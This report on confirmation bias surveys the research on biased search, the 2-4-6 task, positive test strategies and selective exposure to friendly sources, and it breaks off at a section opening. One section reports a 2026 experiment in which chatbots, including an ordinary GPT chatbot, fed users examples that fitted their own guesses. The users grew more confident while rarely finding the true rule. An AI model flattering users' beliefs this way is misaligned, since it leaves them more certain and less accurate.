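# Confirmation bias in choosing evidence and sources, and seeking the strongest opposing arguments as a remedy

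## What confirmation bias in choosing evidence is, and the method proposed against it

Confirmation bias is the tendency to search for, interpret and remember information in ways that favour what one already believes. It can happen without any intention to be unfair. For example, someone who suspects that coffee is bad for them might search for "is coffee harmful" rather than the more neutral "health effects of coffee", then open a page from a site whose warnings about food they already trust. They skip to the conclusion of a study that reports harm, but look for flaws in one that reports none, such as a small sample or funding from a coffee company. A month later, they remember the alarming figure and have forgotten the reassuring one.

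Psychologists usually treat that lack of intent as part of the concept. Nickerson's (1998) review, *Confirmation Bias*, contrasted a lawyer, who builds a one-sided case on purpose, with someone who does so without noticing, and used the term mainly for the second. The bias can come from wanting to protect a cherished belief, but it does not need a motive. Nickerson also reviewed experiments in which people favoured a hypothesis they had no stake in.

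Nickerson's opening definition covers seeking and interpreting evidence. The review also describes experiments on memory, in which people recalled evidence as fitting their theory better than it had. Later authors often include search, interpretation and memory in the definition. Oswald and Grosjean did so in 2004, and Teovanović and Berthet adopt their wording in *On a generality of confirmation bias*. In the coffee example, the choices of question and site belong to search, the uneven scrutiny to interpretation, and the surviving figure to memory.

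This report is mainly about search, which includes the choice of sources. Errors at this stage are hard to repair later, because people can't fairly weigh a study they never opened. The bias also seems to be largest at this stage. Teovanović and Berthet gave 200 people in France nine tasks covering the three stages. In one set, about guessing a number rule, participants chose 87% of the tests that could confirm the rule they were checking and 30% of those that could disconfirm it. The gap was smaller when they judged which pieces of evidence were informative (78% against 65%) and when they identified which results they had seen before (65% against 42%). Teovanović and Berthet warn that psychologists first designed these tasks to detect biased search, which may overstate the bias at that stage. But Vedejová and Čavojová (2021), in *Confirmation bias in information search, interpretation, and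 memory recall*, tested 199 people at all three stages on four controversial topics and also found the bias most often in search. They found it in interpretation only on the more polarising topics, and did not find it in recall.

The question someone starts with can cause much of the bias in the evidence they choose. *Biased Sampling and Causal Estimation of Health-Related Information*, a laboratory study of how people gather medical evidence, told participants to suspect that a drug, Batatrim, caused an allergic syndrome, and let them choose which patients' records to check. One group preferred the records of patients who had taken the drug, and another preferred those of patients who had the syndrome. Participants who checked too few untreated patients could conclude that the causal link was stronger than the records supported. The coffee drinker makes the same mistake by asking how many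 coffee drinkers sleep badly but not how many other people do. If 30% of each group sleeps badly, the figure for coffee drinkers is no evidence against coffee.

### Why a selection of true facts misleads

Bayesian updating is the rule in probability theory for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It needs a starting point, the prior, which is the probability someone gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. Say our coffee drinker gives a probability of 20% to the hypothesis that coffee is harmful, or odds of 1 to 4. It also needs a likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing this evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The result is the posterior, the belief one should hold afterwards:

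posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of studies find harm if coffee is harmful, and 20% find harm if it is harmless, through chance or poor design. A study that finds harm then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. It raises the odds that coffee is harmful from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 43%. A study that finds no harm has a ratio of 0.4 / 0.8 = 1/2, so it halves the odds. Evidence with a ratio of 1 should not change the odds, however well it seems to fit. According to Nickerson, people often overlook the second half of the ratio, asking whether they would expect the evidence if they were right but forgetting to ask whether they would also expect it if they were wrong.

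Suppose there are ten independent studies, and three found harm while seven did not. Someone who reads all ten multiplies the odds by 3 three times and by 1/2 seven times, for a combined ratio of 27/128, or about 0.21. This lowers the probability that coffee is harmful from 20% to 5%. Someone who finds only the three studies that found harm multiplies the odds by 27, which raises the probability from 20% to 87%.

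All three studies are real, and this second reader's arithmetic is correct. The mistake was to treat the three as a fair sample, as if each would have turned up whatever its result. The correct likelihood ratio depends on how the evidence reached the reader. Suppose a friend is convinced that coffee is harmful and will send a study that found harm if any of the ten did. If coffee is harmful, such a study almost certainly exists. If coffee is harmless, the chance that at least one of ten studies finds harm is still 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Receiving the friend's study therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.12, which should raise the reader's probability that coffee is harmful from 20% to 22%. The same study, picked at random, would have justified raising it to 43%.

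In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested whether people make this correction. A computer drew six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one number, guessed whether the average was above or below 100, and then received more numbers from a computerised source. The source showed every remaining number on the side of 100 that the participant had guessed, and added numbers from the other side only when needed to reach a minimum of three. Participants knew this rule and had to pass a quiz on it.

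Suppose the draws were 130, 110, 130, 150, 50 and 90, and the participant saw a 130 first and guessed "above". The source then shows 110, 130 and 150, so the four numbers the participant has seen average 130. Under the rule, the two missing numbers must both be below 100, so a careful participant counts each as 70, the average of the possible values 50, 70 and 90. This gives an estimate of 110, the true average of the six draws.

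Many participants simply averaged the numbers on the screen and ignored the missing ones. Enke compared participants with a control group who received the same information, but with a 70 or a 130 shown in place of each missing number. Relative to the control group, the first group's estimates leaned towards their own first guess. Among participants who followed a stable rule, 87% either corrected fully for the missing numbers or did not correct at all. An on-screen reminder about the missing numbers cut the neglect by about half, which suggests that many people had not thought of them. Neglect rose when Enke made the visible numbers harder to work with, even though the missing ones were no harder to infer.

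These participants had no feelings about the average of six random numbers, and they knew precisely how the source chose what to show. Readers of health news do have feelings about the subject, and they don't know precisely how the source chose what to report. The neglect is probably at least as common outside the laboratory, though the experiment cannot establish that.

People also don't notice when evidence is missing. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, gave 1,261 Americans an article about a school whose water supply was drying up and asked whether it should merge with another school. A control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral point. The other participants read the neutral point and the three arguments for one side only, yet they rated the adequacy of their information and their own competence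 to decide as highly as the control group did. In the control group, 55% recommended merging, compared with about 88% of those who read only the case for it and about 23% of those who read only the case against. Participants who read only one side were also slightly more confident than the control group. Similarly, *Hedonism as a motive for information search*, a set of experiments on why people seek pleasant news, reports that participants who sought out positively slanted information formed more positive beliefs and held them more confidently than beliefs based on more accurate information.

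Gehlbach and colleagues then gave half of the one-sided readers the arguments they had missed. About a third of these readers changed their recommendation. As a group, they now favoured merging about as often as the control group, and their confidence dropped a little. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that first impressions would hold. So supplying the other side can work, at least for people without a long-standing view on the question, and few people would have one about merging two schools they had just read about.

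### The proposed method

If the trouble is a one-sided sample, the obvious remedy is to go and get the other side. The method under examination does this in three steps:

1. Find the strongest case against one's present view.
2. Find the best reply to that case.
3. Look for the best answer to the reply, then the best answer to that, and continue until the replies stop adding anything.

The first step overlaps with steelmanning, the disputed practice of building and answering the strongest form of an opposing argument.

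The opposing case has to be strong for its failure to count as evidence. Bad arguments against a view exist whether the view is true or false, so refuting one has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change the belief. The best opposing argument is more likely to fail if the view is true, so refuting it should strengthen the belief. Nickerson makes the same point about science: a hypothesis gains more support when highly competent researchers try hard to disprove it and fail than when the attempt is half-hearted.

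The second and third steps are needed because one good opposing argument is itself a one-sided sample. Suppose the coffee drinker's case for harm rests on a study in which heavy drinkers fell ill more often. A strong objection would be that heavy coffee drinkers might also smoke more, and that smoking could explain the illness. A reader who stops there may drop a correct belief. The best reply might cite a second study that compared only people who had never smoked. The objector might answer that this study relied on people's own reports of their smoking, and the next reply might be that the result holds in places where hardly anyone smokes. Eventually a new reply only restates an old one, or raises a doubt so small that its likelihood ratio is close to 1. That gives "stop adding anything" a fairly definite meaning, even if nobody can compute the ratio in practice.

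People left to themselves tend to stop searching much earlier. Nickerson reports a prevailing opinion among researchers that people often stop at the first plausible explanation, and adds that confirmation bias then makes this worse because what they look at afterwards tends to bolster their premature conclusion. There is no agreed rule for how long to search. The order in which people consider reasons may also matter. In an experiment by Hoch that Nickerson describes, people who listed reasons to expect an event before reasons against it judged the event more likely than people who listed them in the reverse order. Following an exchange to its end does not remove this advantage for the side that speaks first.

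Some older evidence suggests that looking for contrary reasons helps. Nickerson cites several experiments in which giving reasons against one's own answer reduced overconfidence, though generally without eliminating it, and notes that most people don't do this unless prompted. Axt and To (2024) include the instruction to "consider the opposite", which asks people why they might be wrong, among the established techniques for reducing bias in judgement in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* That instruction relies on what people can think of themselves, while the three-step method has them look for arguments other people have made. This should help when the missing evidence is something they have never heard of, but it also takes much more time.

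The ten coffee studies show a weakness in the method. A reader who collects only the best study on each side has one finding of harm, with a ratio of 3, and one finding of no harm, with a ratio of 1/2. Together they raise the probability of harm from 20% to 27%, while the full set of ten would lower it to 5%. Taking one study from each side makes lopsided evidence look balanced. The method avoids this only if "the strongest case" means the whole case, including the fact that seven of the ten studies found no harm.

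### Three ways to judge whether it works

A method like this could succeed by one measure and fail by another. The most direct measure is accuracy, or whether people's beliefs end up closer to the truth. Another is issue polarisation, which is how far apart groups are in their opinions on questions of policy or fact. A third is affective polarisation, which is dislike and distrust between political groups, regardless of how much they disagree on the issues.

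Accuracy, issue polarisation and affective polarisation can change independently. Suppose one group puts the probability that coffee is harmful at 87% and another puts it at 5%, the figure the full evidence supports. If they talk and both settle on 46%, issue polarisation disappears, but the second group's estimate becomes less accurate. Or suppose both groups keep their estimates, but each learns that the other has reasons and stops regarding its members as fools. Affective polarisation falls, while accuracy and issue polarisation stay the same.

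One-sided evidence could lead people to dislike those who disagree with them, as well as to make mistakes. In the school experiment, each group guessed that between 62% and 68% of people would make the same decision they had. Someone who expects most people to agree, and does not realize they lack information, may well attribute disagreement to stupidity or bias. Gehlbach and colleagues did not measure dislike, so this is a conjecture.

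Accuracy is the hardest of the three to study because it requires a known right answer, which Enke's number task was designed to have. Most political disputes lack one, and experiments on them more often measure how far opinions move or how people feel about their opponents.

Psychologists often report such changes as an effect size d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). In the school experiment, people who read half the arguments rated their confidence at 71 out of 100 on average, and those who read all of them rated it at 65. The standard deviation was 21, so d was about 0.3. Values of d are comparable only between studies with similar designs. Teovanović and Berthet report a d of 1.18 for bias in search, but they compared two kinds of choice made by the same people and divided the average difference by the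 spread of those differences, so their result does not show an effect four times as large as the one on confidence.

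## The 2-4-6 task: testing a guess only where it should succeed

Teovanović and Berthet found this one-sided search on number-rule problems that resemble a much older task. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To discover the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for choosing each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. They kept a written record of his answers, so they did not have to remember them. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

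The rule was that the numbers increase, but Wason designed the task knowing that 2-4-6 suggests something narrower, such as "numbers going up by two". Every set that goes up by two also increases, so a student who guesses this and tries only sets like 8-10-12, 14-16-18 and 100-102-104 will hear "yes" each time and never learn that the guess is too narrow.

Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), a paper that gives the same task to language models, 21 of the 29 students eventually found the rule. The six who were right the first time had tried an average of eight sets before announcing, and about 21% of those sets got a "no". The 22 who were wrong had tried fewer than four on average, and about 4% of those sets got a "no". Fifteen of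 the 22 had tried no set that conflicted with any of the reasons they had written down.

One 19-year-old student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, and announced that two is added each time. When Wason told her this was wrong, she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99, and announced that the middle number is the average of the other two. She then announced that neighbouring numbers differ by the same amount, and later that one always adds the same number, which were both much the same rule in new words. She found the real rule after 17 minutes, once she had tried 1-4-9, where the gaps are uneven. Other students also reworded a rule that Wason had just rejected. He compared this to magical thinking, in which people explain a spell's failure by assuming it was mispronounced.

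To find out that a guess is too narrow, the student needs a set that doesn't fit the guess but still gets a "yes", as 1-4-9 did. Getting a "no" is not enough. The set 6-4-2 gets a "no", but "going up by two" predicts that answer too.

Wason considered whether the students had mistaken the task for an ordinary number-series puzzle, which has one right answer. This might explain a first wrong announcement, but it is a poor explanation for the nine who went on to announce another wrong rule, since they had already learned that a rule could fit everything they had seen and still be wrong.

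### When positive tests are the better choice

Wason described his students as seeking confirmation. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, thought he had confused this with a positive test strategy, in which the students tested a guess by checking cases where it predicts a "yes". For someone who guesses "going up by two", 8-10-12 is a positive test and 2-4-7 is a negative test. A positive test can still show that the guess is wrong, and in many situations it is the test most likely to do so.

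To see when, let H be the set of cases that fit the guess, and T the set that fit the true rule. Klayman and Ha distinguish five ways H and T can be related. In the table, the guess is always "going up by two" and the true rule varies.

| How H and T are related | True rule | Can a positive test refute the guess? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H lies inside T | Increasing numbers | No | Yes: 2-4-7 gets a "yes" |
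| H and T partly overlap | Three even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 gets a "no" | Yes: 4-6-2 gets a "yes" |
| T lies inside H | Consecutive even numbers | Yes: 1-3-5 gets a "no" | No |
| H and T share nothing | Impossible here, since 2-4-6 fits both | Yes, every time | Sometimes |
| H and T are the same | Going up by two | No | No |

The first row is Wason's task, and the third is the reverse. Klayman and Ha also give the example of a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to sell a product. If any visual advertisement would work, the manufacturer can discover this only by trying something other than television. If only prime-time commercials work, trying magazines and radio won't reveal the mistake, because they will fail as expected. The manufacturer has to run commercials at other hours and see them fail.

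People usually can't tell which row they are in, but they can estimate which kind of test is more likely to expose a mistake. A positive test refutes the guess H when a case that fits H does not fit the true rule T, which has probability P(not T given H). A negative test refutes H when a case that does not fit H does fit T, which has probability P(T given not H).

In Klayman and Ha's example, with invented figures, an astronomer has a guess about which stars have planets. Of 1,000 stars, 100 have planets, so P(T) = 0.1. The guess also picks out 100 stars, so P(H) = 0.1, and half of those have planets, so P(T given H) = 0.5.

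- Of the 100 stars that the guess picks out, 50 have no planets. A positive test therefore refutes the guess with probability 50/100 = 0.50.
- The 50 stars with planets that the guess missed are scattered among the other 900. A negative test refutes the guess with probability 50/900, or about 0.056.

Pointing the telescope at a star that should have planets is nine times as likely to show that the guess is wrong. When H and T are the same size, the guess wrongly includes as many cases as it wrongly leaves out, which gives a general formula:

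P(T given not H) = P(not T given H) × P(H) / (1 − P(H))

The fraction at the end is less than 1 whenever H covers less than half of all cases, so positive tests are then the better choice. Klayman and Ha argue that this is usually the case, because people mostly try to explain uncommon things, such as schizophrenia, and seldom take a guess seriously if it picks out far too many or far too few cases.

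Wason's task does not meet the second of these conditions. Its true rule is fairly uncommon. Three different numbers can be arranged in six orders, and only one of those is increasing, so about a sixth of all sets fit. But hardly any sets go up by exactly two, so the guess is much too narrow, and every set that fits it also fits the true rule. P(T given H) is therefore 1 and P(not T given H) is 0, which means that no number of positive tests can refute the guess. A negative test picked at random would refute it about one time in six.

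In real research a single contrary result may be an error, and even the best possible rule gets some cases wrong. Klayman and Ha therefore suggest taking the chance of failure for each kind of test, subtracting the chance that the best possible rule would fail it, and choosing the kind with the larger remainder. If the best rule fails both kinds equally often, the subtraction doesn't change which kind to choose.

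Their positive test strategy also includes a second kind of test, which Wason's students had no opportunity to use. One takes cases already known to belong to T and checks whether the guess covers them. The astronomer would look at stars known to have planets. Half of them fall outside the guess, so the chance of refuting it is again 0.50. This test finds the same kind of mistake as a negative test (planets where the guess predicted none), but nine times as often.

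People don't necessarily work out these probabilities. Klayman and Ha think people use positive testing by default, because it often works, and keep using it where it doesn't. For example, a university admissions panel sees how the students it admitted get on, but not how the applicants it rejected would have done. It can find out only which admissions were mistakes, so its criteria may become too strict. Typing "is coffee harmful" into a search engine is also a positive test.

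Other tests are bad because they barely distinguish a true guess from a false one. In experiments that Klayman and Ha review, people who wanted to know whether someone was an extrovert often chose to ask how that person would liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts give similar answers to this question, so the answer has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Asking a possible introvert "Are you shy?" is also a positive test, but a far more useful one.

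### Telling people to look for counterexamples

*A Comparison of Disconfirmatory, Confirmatory and Control Strategies on Wason's 2-4-6 Task* (1984) reports that most earlier attempts to improve performance by telling people to try more negative tests had failed, though such advice should help if Wason's students failed because they tried too few. In one series of experiments, participants readily followed advice to look for disconfirming sets but found the rule no more efficiently.

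In *Disconfirmation and Dual Hypotheses* (1987), Gorman, Stafford and Gorman used an even broader rule, which required only that the three numbers be different. Participants told to disconfirm proposed more sets that conflicted with their guesses, but they still could not get the information they needed and did not do significantly better than the others.

Klayman and Ha's analysis suggests why. "Seeking disconfirmation" can mean testing a case that doesn't fit the guess (a negative test) or testing a case that is likely to prove the guess wrong. These are the same in Wason's original task but can differ elsewhere. If the rule is "three different numbers" and someone guesses "any three numbers", they can't run a negative test, because every set fits the guess. Only a positive test with a repeated number, such as 4-4-7, can refute the guess, because it fits the guess but breaks the rule.

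A change in wording worked much better. Experimenters told participants that every set was either "DAX" or "MED" and asked them to find the rule for each. DAX meant increasing numbers, and MED meant everything else. Klayman and Ha report that participants used even fewer negative tests than usual but ran positive tests on both rules, and many more participants solved the task. They no longer had to try to prove themselves wrong, because a set that was not DAX was now an example of MED, whose rule they were also trying to find.

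Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025), in *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, describe later experiments by Gale and Ball in which success depended on the contrasting example participants were given. About 75% succeeded when given 6-4-2 as an example of MED, compared with about 34% for 9-8-1 and about 20% for 4-4-4. Of the three, only 6-4-2 differs from 2-4-6 in direction alone, which is the property the rule concerns.

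Branchini and colleagues then tried to teach people to find such contrasts for themselves. They divided 180 people into three equal groups and gave everyone three chances to announce the original rule. One group learned to list the properties of 2-4-6 one at a time, name the opposite of each, and test a set with the opposite property. "Even" would lead them to try odd numbers, and "increasing" to try decreasing ones. In this group, 78% found the rule, compared with 38% of those who listed properties without opposites and 37% of those with no training. The opposites group took longer, but tried fewer sets before each announcement than the untrained group. Its members repeated themselves less and tried a descending set sooner.

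Contrary tests can help a great deal when people apply them to one property after another. In this puzzle, though, the property that matters is visible in the first example, and "increasing" has an obvious opposite. Branchini and colleagues warn against generalising from a single task. In other questions, the relevant property may be harder to notice. Someone who wonders whether coffee is harmful, for example, may not think of smoking as a property of coffee drinkers.

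### When a chatbot chooses the examples

Wason's students chose their own tests, but people who ask someone else for evidence also depend on what that source chooses to give them. A February 2026 experiment with 557 participants examined what happens when the source is a chatbot. The experimenters changed the rule to "all the numbers are even". Participants guessed the rule, rated how likely they were to be right, and received further examples over three rounds under one of five conditions.

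| What participants received | Share who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Random sequences that fitted the rule | 29.5% |
| Sequences chosen to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Replies from a chatbot with instructions to be agreeable | 11.8% |
| Sequences chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% |
| Replies from an ordinary GPT chatbot with no special instructions | 5.9% |

Confidence moved in the opposite direction. Between the first and last rounds, it rose by 5 points with the ordinary chatbot and by 10 with confirming sequences, but fell by 21 with contradicting sequences and by 57 with random ones. Most people who saw random sequences also failed to find the rule, but they had good reason to be less sure of a wrong guess.

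The experimenters also argued mathematically that perfect reasoning would not protect people here. Someone who updates by Bayes' rule but mistakes examples drawn from their own guess for examples drawn from the world becomes more confident without, on average, getting closer to the truth.

Suppose, for example, that 100 people each think there is an 80% chance that the rule is "even numbers going up by two" and a 20% chance that it is "any even numbers", which is the true rule. Their guesses follow the same odds, so 80 people guess the narrow rule and 20 guess the broad one. A chatbot shows each person one set of numbers drawn from the rule that person guessed. A set drawn from the narrow rule always goes up by two, while one drawn from the broad rule might do so a tenth of the time.

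So 82 people see a set going up by two: all 80 who guessed the narrow rule and 2 of the 20 who guessed the broad one. The set has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.1 = 10 in favour of the narrow rule, which raises that rule's odds from 4:1 to 40:1, a probability of about 98%. The other 18 people see a set that breaks the narrow rule, so their probability for it drops to zero. The average probability of the narrow rule across all 100 people is 82 × 40/41 ÷ 100, or 80%, the same as before the test. But average confidence in one's own guess rises in both groups, from 80% to 98% among those who guessed the narrow rule and from 20% to 90% among those who guessed the broad one.

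The average stays put because of a general property of Bayesian updating. For any hypothesis h and possible data d,

Σ P(d) × P(h given d) = P(h)

where the sum runs over all the data one might see, weighted by how strongly one expects to see them. Examples drawn from people's own guesses arrive, overall, exactly as often as their beliefs led them to expect, so they can't shift the average belief. Examples drawn from the true rule can. Only 10 of the 100 people would then see a set going up by two, and the average probability of the narrow rule would fall from 80% to about 10%. If everyone had guessed the likelier, narrow rule, the chatbot's examples would have moved all 100 people further from the truth.

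Random sequences had a large advantage in the real experiment, but some of it may come from who dropped out. In that condition, 16.1% of participants had no usable confidence rating, against 1.8% of those who saw confirming sequences, and people who were making no progress may have been the most likely to leave. If the same share of participants were missing from the count of discoveries, and all of them had failed to find the rule, the discovery rate would fall from 29.5% to about 25%, still well above the other four conditions. The comparison between random sequences and the ordinary chatbot was also exploratory, meaning that the experimenters had not committed to it in advance.

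The evidence on contradicting sequences is weaker. The difference between 14.1% and 8.4% was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that they helped more people find the rule than confirming sequences did. They did better than the ordinary chatbot, but that difference was barely significant on a one-tailed test.

Random examples might work better than examples picked to contradict the guess because they can both show that a narrow guess is wrong and suggest what should replace it. Each random sequence was known to fit the true rule, so comparing it with the guess was the second kind of positive test that Klayman and Ha describe. A narrow guess will fail most such tests. Someone who guesses "going up by two" and sees 2-4-8 knows that the guess is wrong, but may only change it to "increasing even numbers". The numbers in 88-14-52 and 6-70-6 have little in common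 except being even. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

An opponent's best argument is more like the contradicting sequence, because someone chose it because it conflicts with one's current view. It may show that the view is wrong but still be a poor guide to what is right. This is a reason to look for a representative summary of the evidence, such as the full list of ten coffee studies, before seeking the strongest case against one's view.

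Often there is no such summary, and arguments can't be sampled at random. The opposites training is then a more practical model. A person lists what their view depends on and looks for evidence against each item. But the training succeeded with people who had known their hypothesis for only a few minutes and had no reason to want it to be true.

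## Choosing between friendly and hostile sources in the laboratory

Wason's students tested guesses they had just made, but people more often come to a question with a view they already hold and choose whom to listen to. Selective exposure means choosing sources or messages that agree with one's views over ones that disagree. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1950s, but the first review, in 1965, found little evidence of it.

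Leon Festinger, an American social psychologist, predicted selective exposure in 1957 from his theory of cognitive dissonance. Dissonance is the discomfort of noticing that two of one's beliefs conflict, or that a belief conflicts with something one has done. Festinger argued that people committed to a view or decision gather supporting information and neglect the rest because doing so spares them this discomfort. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) describes an early test whose result matched this prediction. In 1961 Adams asked mothers whether heredity or environment mattered more in a child's development, then let them choose between two speeches on the question. The mothers overwhelmingly chose the speech that supported their own view.

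Freedman and Sears reviewed 14 research reports in 1965. They accepted that people mostly encounter information they agree with, but thought this was because such information predominates in their surroundings. When experimenters let people choose freely, the results were as likely to contradict Festinger's prediction as to support it. In the mid-1980s, two reviewers with about twice as many reports concluded that people do prefer agreeable information under some conditions, such as when they are strongly committed to their view.

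Hart and colleagues calculated an average across the experiments, which none of these reviewers had done. They used meta-analysis, a statistical method for combining the results of many studies. They found 91 suitable studies, which had tested just under 8,000 people in 300 separate groups.

In the standard experiment, participants first state an opinion, report a habit such as smoking, or make a decision, such as whether to extend a shop manager's contract. The experimenter then offers them a list of articles on the same subject, showing only titles or short summaries. Half the articles support the participant's position and half oppose it, most often two of each. The experimenter counts how many of each kind the participant chooses.

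Hart and colleagues left out experiments on positive testing, such as the one about questions for a possible extrovert, because a positive test can produce an unwelcome result. Someone who picks an article called "Why the manager should stay" has a much better idea of what they will read.

Across all 300 groups, participants preferred friendly information with an average d of 0.36. To turn this into odds, Hart and colleagues used the relation

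ln(odds) = 1.81 × d

which gives odds of about 1.92 to 1. If a person must pick one of two articles, that means a 66% chance of picking the friendly one, or roughly two choices in three. For political issues, d was 0.46, or about seven choices in ten. This is a clear preference, but it is far from a refusal to hear the other side.

A meta-analysis can exaggerate an effect if journals reject studies with null results. Hart and colleagues checked for this with a funnel plot, which plots each study's result against its sample size. Results from small studies scatter more widely than those from large ones, so if small studies with weak or null results had gone unpublished, part of the scatter would be missing. They saw no such gap. They also checked whether the results followed a normal distribution and found nothing suspicious.

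These checks are limited because they rely partly on reading a graph and because 279 of the 300 groups came from journal articles. The few groups from other sources do not suggest that journals inflated the average. Eight groups from unpublished documents had an average d of 0.28, and seven from dissertations and theses averaged 1.00. Hart and colleagues suggest that the long dispute over selective exposure made editors willing to publish null results. They also found larger effects in more recent studies, possibly because methods had improved. This may help explain why the 1965 review found so little.

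### What strengthens or reverses the preference

Results varied widely around the average. In a 1965 experiment by Sears, two groups preferred information that opposed their view (d = −0.50 and −0.64). In Brock's experiment on smoking the same year, two groups preferred friendly information (d = 2.24 and 3.32). Hart and colleagues looked for conditions that might explain such differences. The figures below come only from studies that compared different levels of a given condition, so they are less likely to reflect differences between unrelated experiments.

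| Condition | d when high | d when moderate | d when low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the view | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| Confidence in the view | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Relevance to lasting values | 0.80 | – | 0.33 |
| Closed-mindedness | 0.69 | – | 0.11 |
| Quality of the friendly information | 0.55 | – | −0.01 |
| Quality of the hostile information | 0.38 | – | 0.13 |
| Usefulness of friendly information compared with hostile | 0.54 | 0.19 (equal) | −0.39 |

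The preference for friendly information was strongest among people who were committed to a view or lacked confidence. Committed people had put effort into the view, chosen it freely or expected to defend it in public. Confident people felt sure that the view was correct, or that they were good at judging such things. The finding fits Festinger's idea that people avoid threats, because a confident person has less to fear from an opposing article.

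Participants favoured friendly information more strongly when the hostile information was of high quality, whereas people who wanted only to be accurate should be keener to read the other side when an expert presents it. Experimenters usually varied quality by changing the supposed author, for example from an economics professor to a 15-year-old student. The effect was not significant under the more cautious of the two statistical models that Hart and colleagues used. But there was no sign that better opposing arguments attracted more readers, which is a difficulty for anyone who recommends seeking the strongest ones.

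Usefulness had the largest effect. When hostile information was more useful for the participants' task, such as preparing for a debate, the preference reversed, and they chose the hostile item about two times in three. This figure comes from only 11 groups, but it suggests that people will read the other side if they have a use for it. Hart and colleagues interpret it as evidence of a desire for accuracy. That may be too generous, because someone who collects an opponent's arguments to rebut them is not necessarily open to persuasion.

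Making the issue matter more to participants did not significantly reduce the bias. In studies that varied whether the issue could affect participants' own lives or rewards, d was 0.22 when it could and 0.28 when it could not.

Most of the 300 groups were made up of university students, and their average d was 0.35. The average was 0.66 in the 13 groups that included other adults. Hart and colleagues suggest that older people have more settled views and more practice at choosing what to read, so the overall average may understate the bias among adults in general.

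### Discomfort or distrust?

Many of these results fit the dissonance theory, but the experiments recorded what people chose, not how they felt. In *Cognitive Dissonance or Credibility?*, Metzger, Hartsell and Flanagin (2015) measured people's discomfort and compared the dissonance explanation with another, that people find friendly sources more believable.

The researchers recruited 2,146 American adults and showed each one a screenshot of one story on one news site. The conservative sites were Fox News and the blog RedState, the liberal ones were NPR and the blog Liberal Oasis, and the balanced ones were CNN and the blog The Moderate Voice. The story was about either gay marriage or funding cuts to Planned Parenthood, a family-planning organisation. Participants then rated their discomfort, the site's credibility and how likely they were to choose it again, on scales from 1 to 5. The table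 gives the averages for participants who identified with a liberal or conservative party.

| Rating | Hostile site | Balanced site | Friendly site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discomfort | 2.92 | 2.58 | 2.36 |
| Credibility of the site | 2.31 | 3.14 | 3.05 |
| Likelihood of choosing it again | 1.70 | 2.34 | 2.52 |

Hostile sites did cause more discomfort, but average discomfort was still just below the middle of the scale. Balanced sites also caused more discomfort than friendly ones, yet participants were not significantly less willing to return to them. Participants rated balanced and friendly sites as similarly credible and hostile sites as much less credible, the same pattern as their willingness to return. Metzger and colleagues conclude that credibility explains selective exposure better than discomfort does.

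The experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations, discomfort and distrust. The discomfort scale included statements such as "I like this news source" (scored in reverse), and disagreeing with that statement might equally reflect distrust. Participants might also have called a source unreliable to relieve the discomfort it caused. The comparisons between sites used fewer than half of the participants, partly because Metzger and colleagues dropped everyone who misjudged a site's political leaning. And participants did not choose what they read, although Festinger's theory concerns people who have made a choice.

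The case against discomfort has another gap. People choose a source before they read it, so the discomfort they expect guides their choice. *Selective Exposure Partly Relies on Faulty Affective Forecasts* (Dorison, Minson and Rogers, 2019) compared how bad people thought they would feel with how bad they did feel, in five studies with 2,455 participants in total, and found that people overestimated their discomfort. Hillary Clinton's voters overestimated how unpleasant it would be to watch Donald Trump's inaugural address and to read statements by people who had voted for him. Democrats and Republicans both made the same mistake about speeches by senators from the other party.

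The error arose because people underestimated how much they would agree with their opponents. In the last two studies, correcting the forecasts reduced selective exposure by 24% to 34%. This can reconcile Festinger's theory with the mild discomfort that Metzger and colleagues measured, since people may avoid a hostile source because they expect it to feel worse than it would. But most of the preference remained after the correction, so wrong forecasts can explain only part of it.

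In a review of the competing theories, Minson and Dorison compare dissonance with reluctance to make a mental effort and with naïve realism, the illusion that one sees the world objectively. Someone with this illusion can easily explain disagreement by assuming that the other person is misinformed or biased. Minson and Dorison find the strongest evidence for naïve realism, though they say the theories need more systematic testing. Their conclusion is close to the credibility explanation, because people who treat their own view as fact will distrust a source that contradicts it.

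This distrust can persist after someone has read the other side, so getting people to open a hostile article is not enough if they have already decided not to believe it. *Biases in Information Selection and Processing* (2024) reports a survey experiment from the COVID-19 pandemic in which respondents chose between an optimistic and a pessimistic headline, then received one of the two articles at random. Pessimists tended to prefer the pessimistic headline. Respondents gave less weight to the information in an article they had not wanted.

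Some people may also choose with an audience in mind. *The contingent reputational benefits of selective exposure*, by Moore, Dorison and Minson, reports that tailoring one's choice of information can bring social benefits, depending on the kind of dealings observers expect to have with the person later. The people making the choice do not anticipate this. In the experiments that Hart and colleagues collected, the preference for friendly information was weaker when participants were not anonymous (0.32, compared with 0.45 when they were), which suggests that some of them wanted to look fair-minded.

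### When the friendly source is the better choice

Preferring friendly sources can also be rational, even for someone who cares only about being right. This depends on whether the sources distort, by making false claims for their own side, or omit facts that don't suit them.

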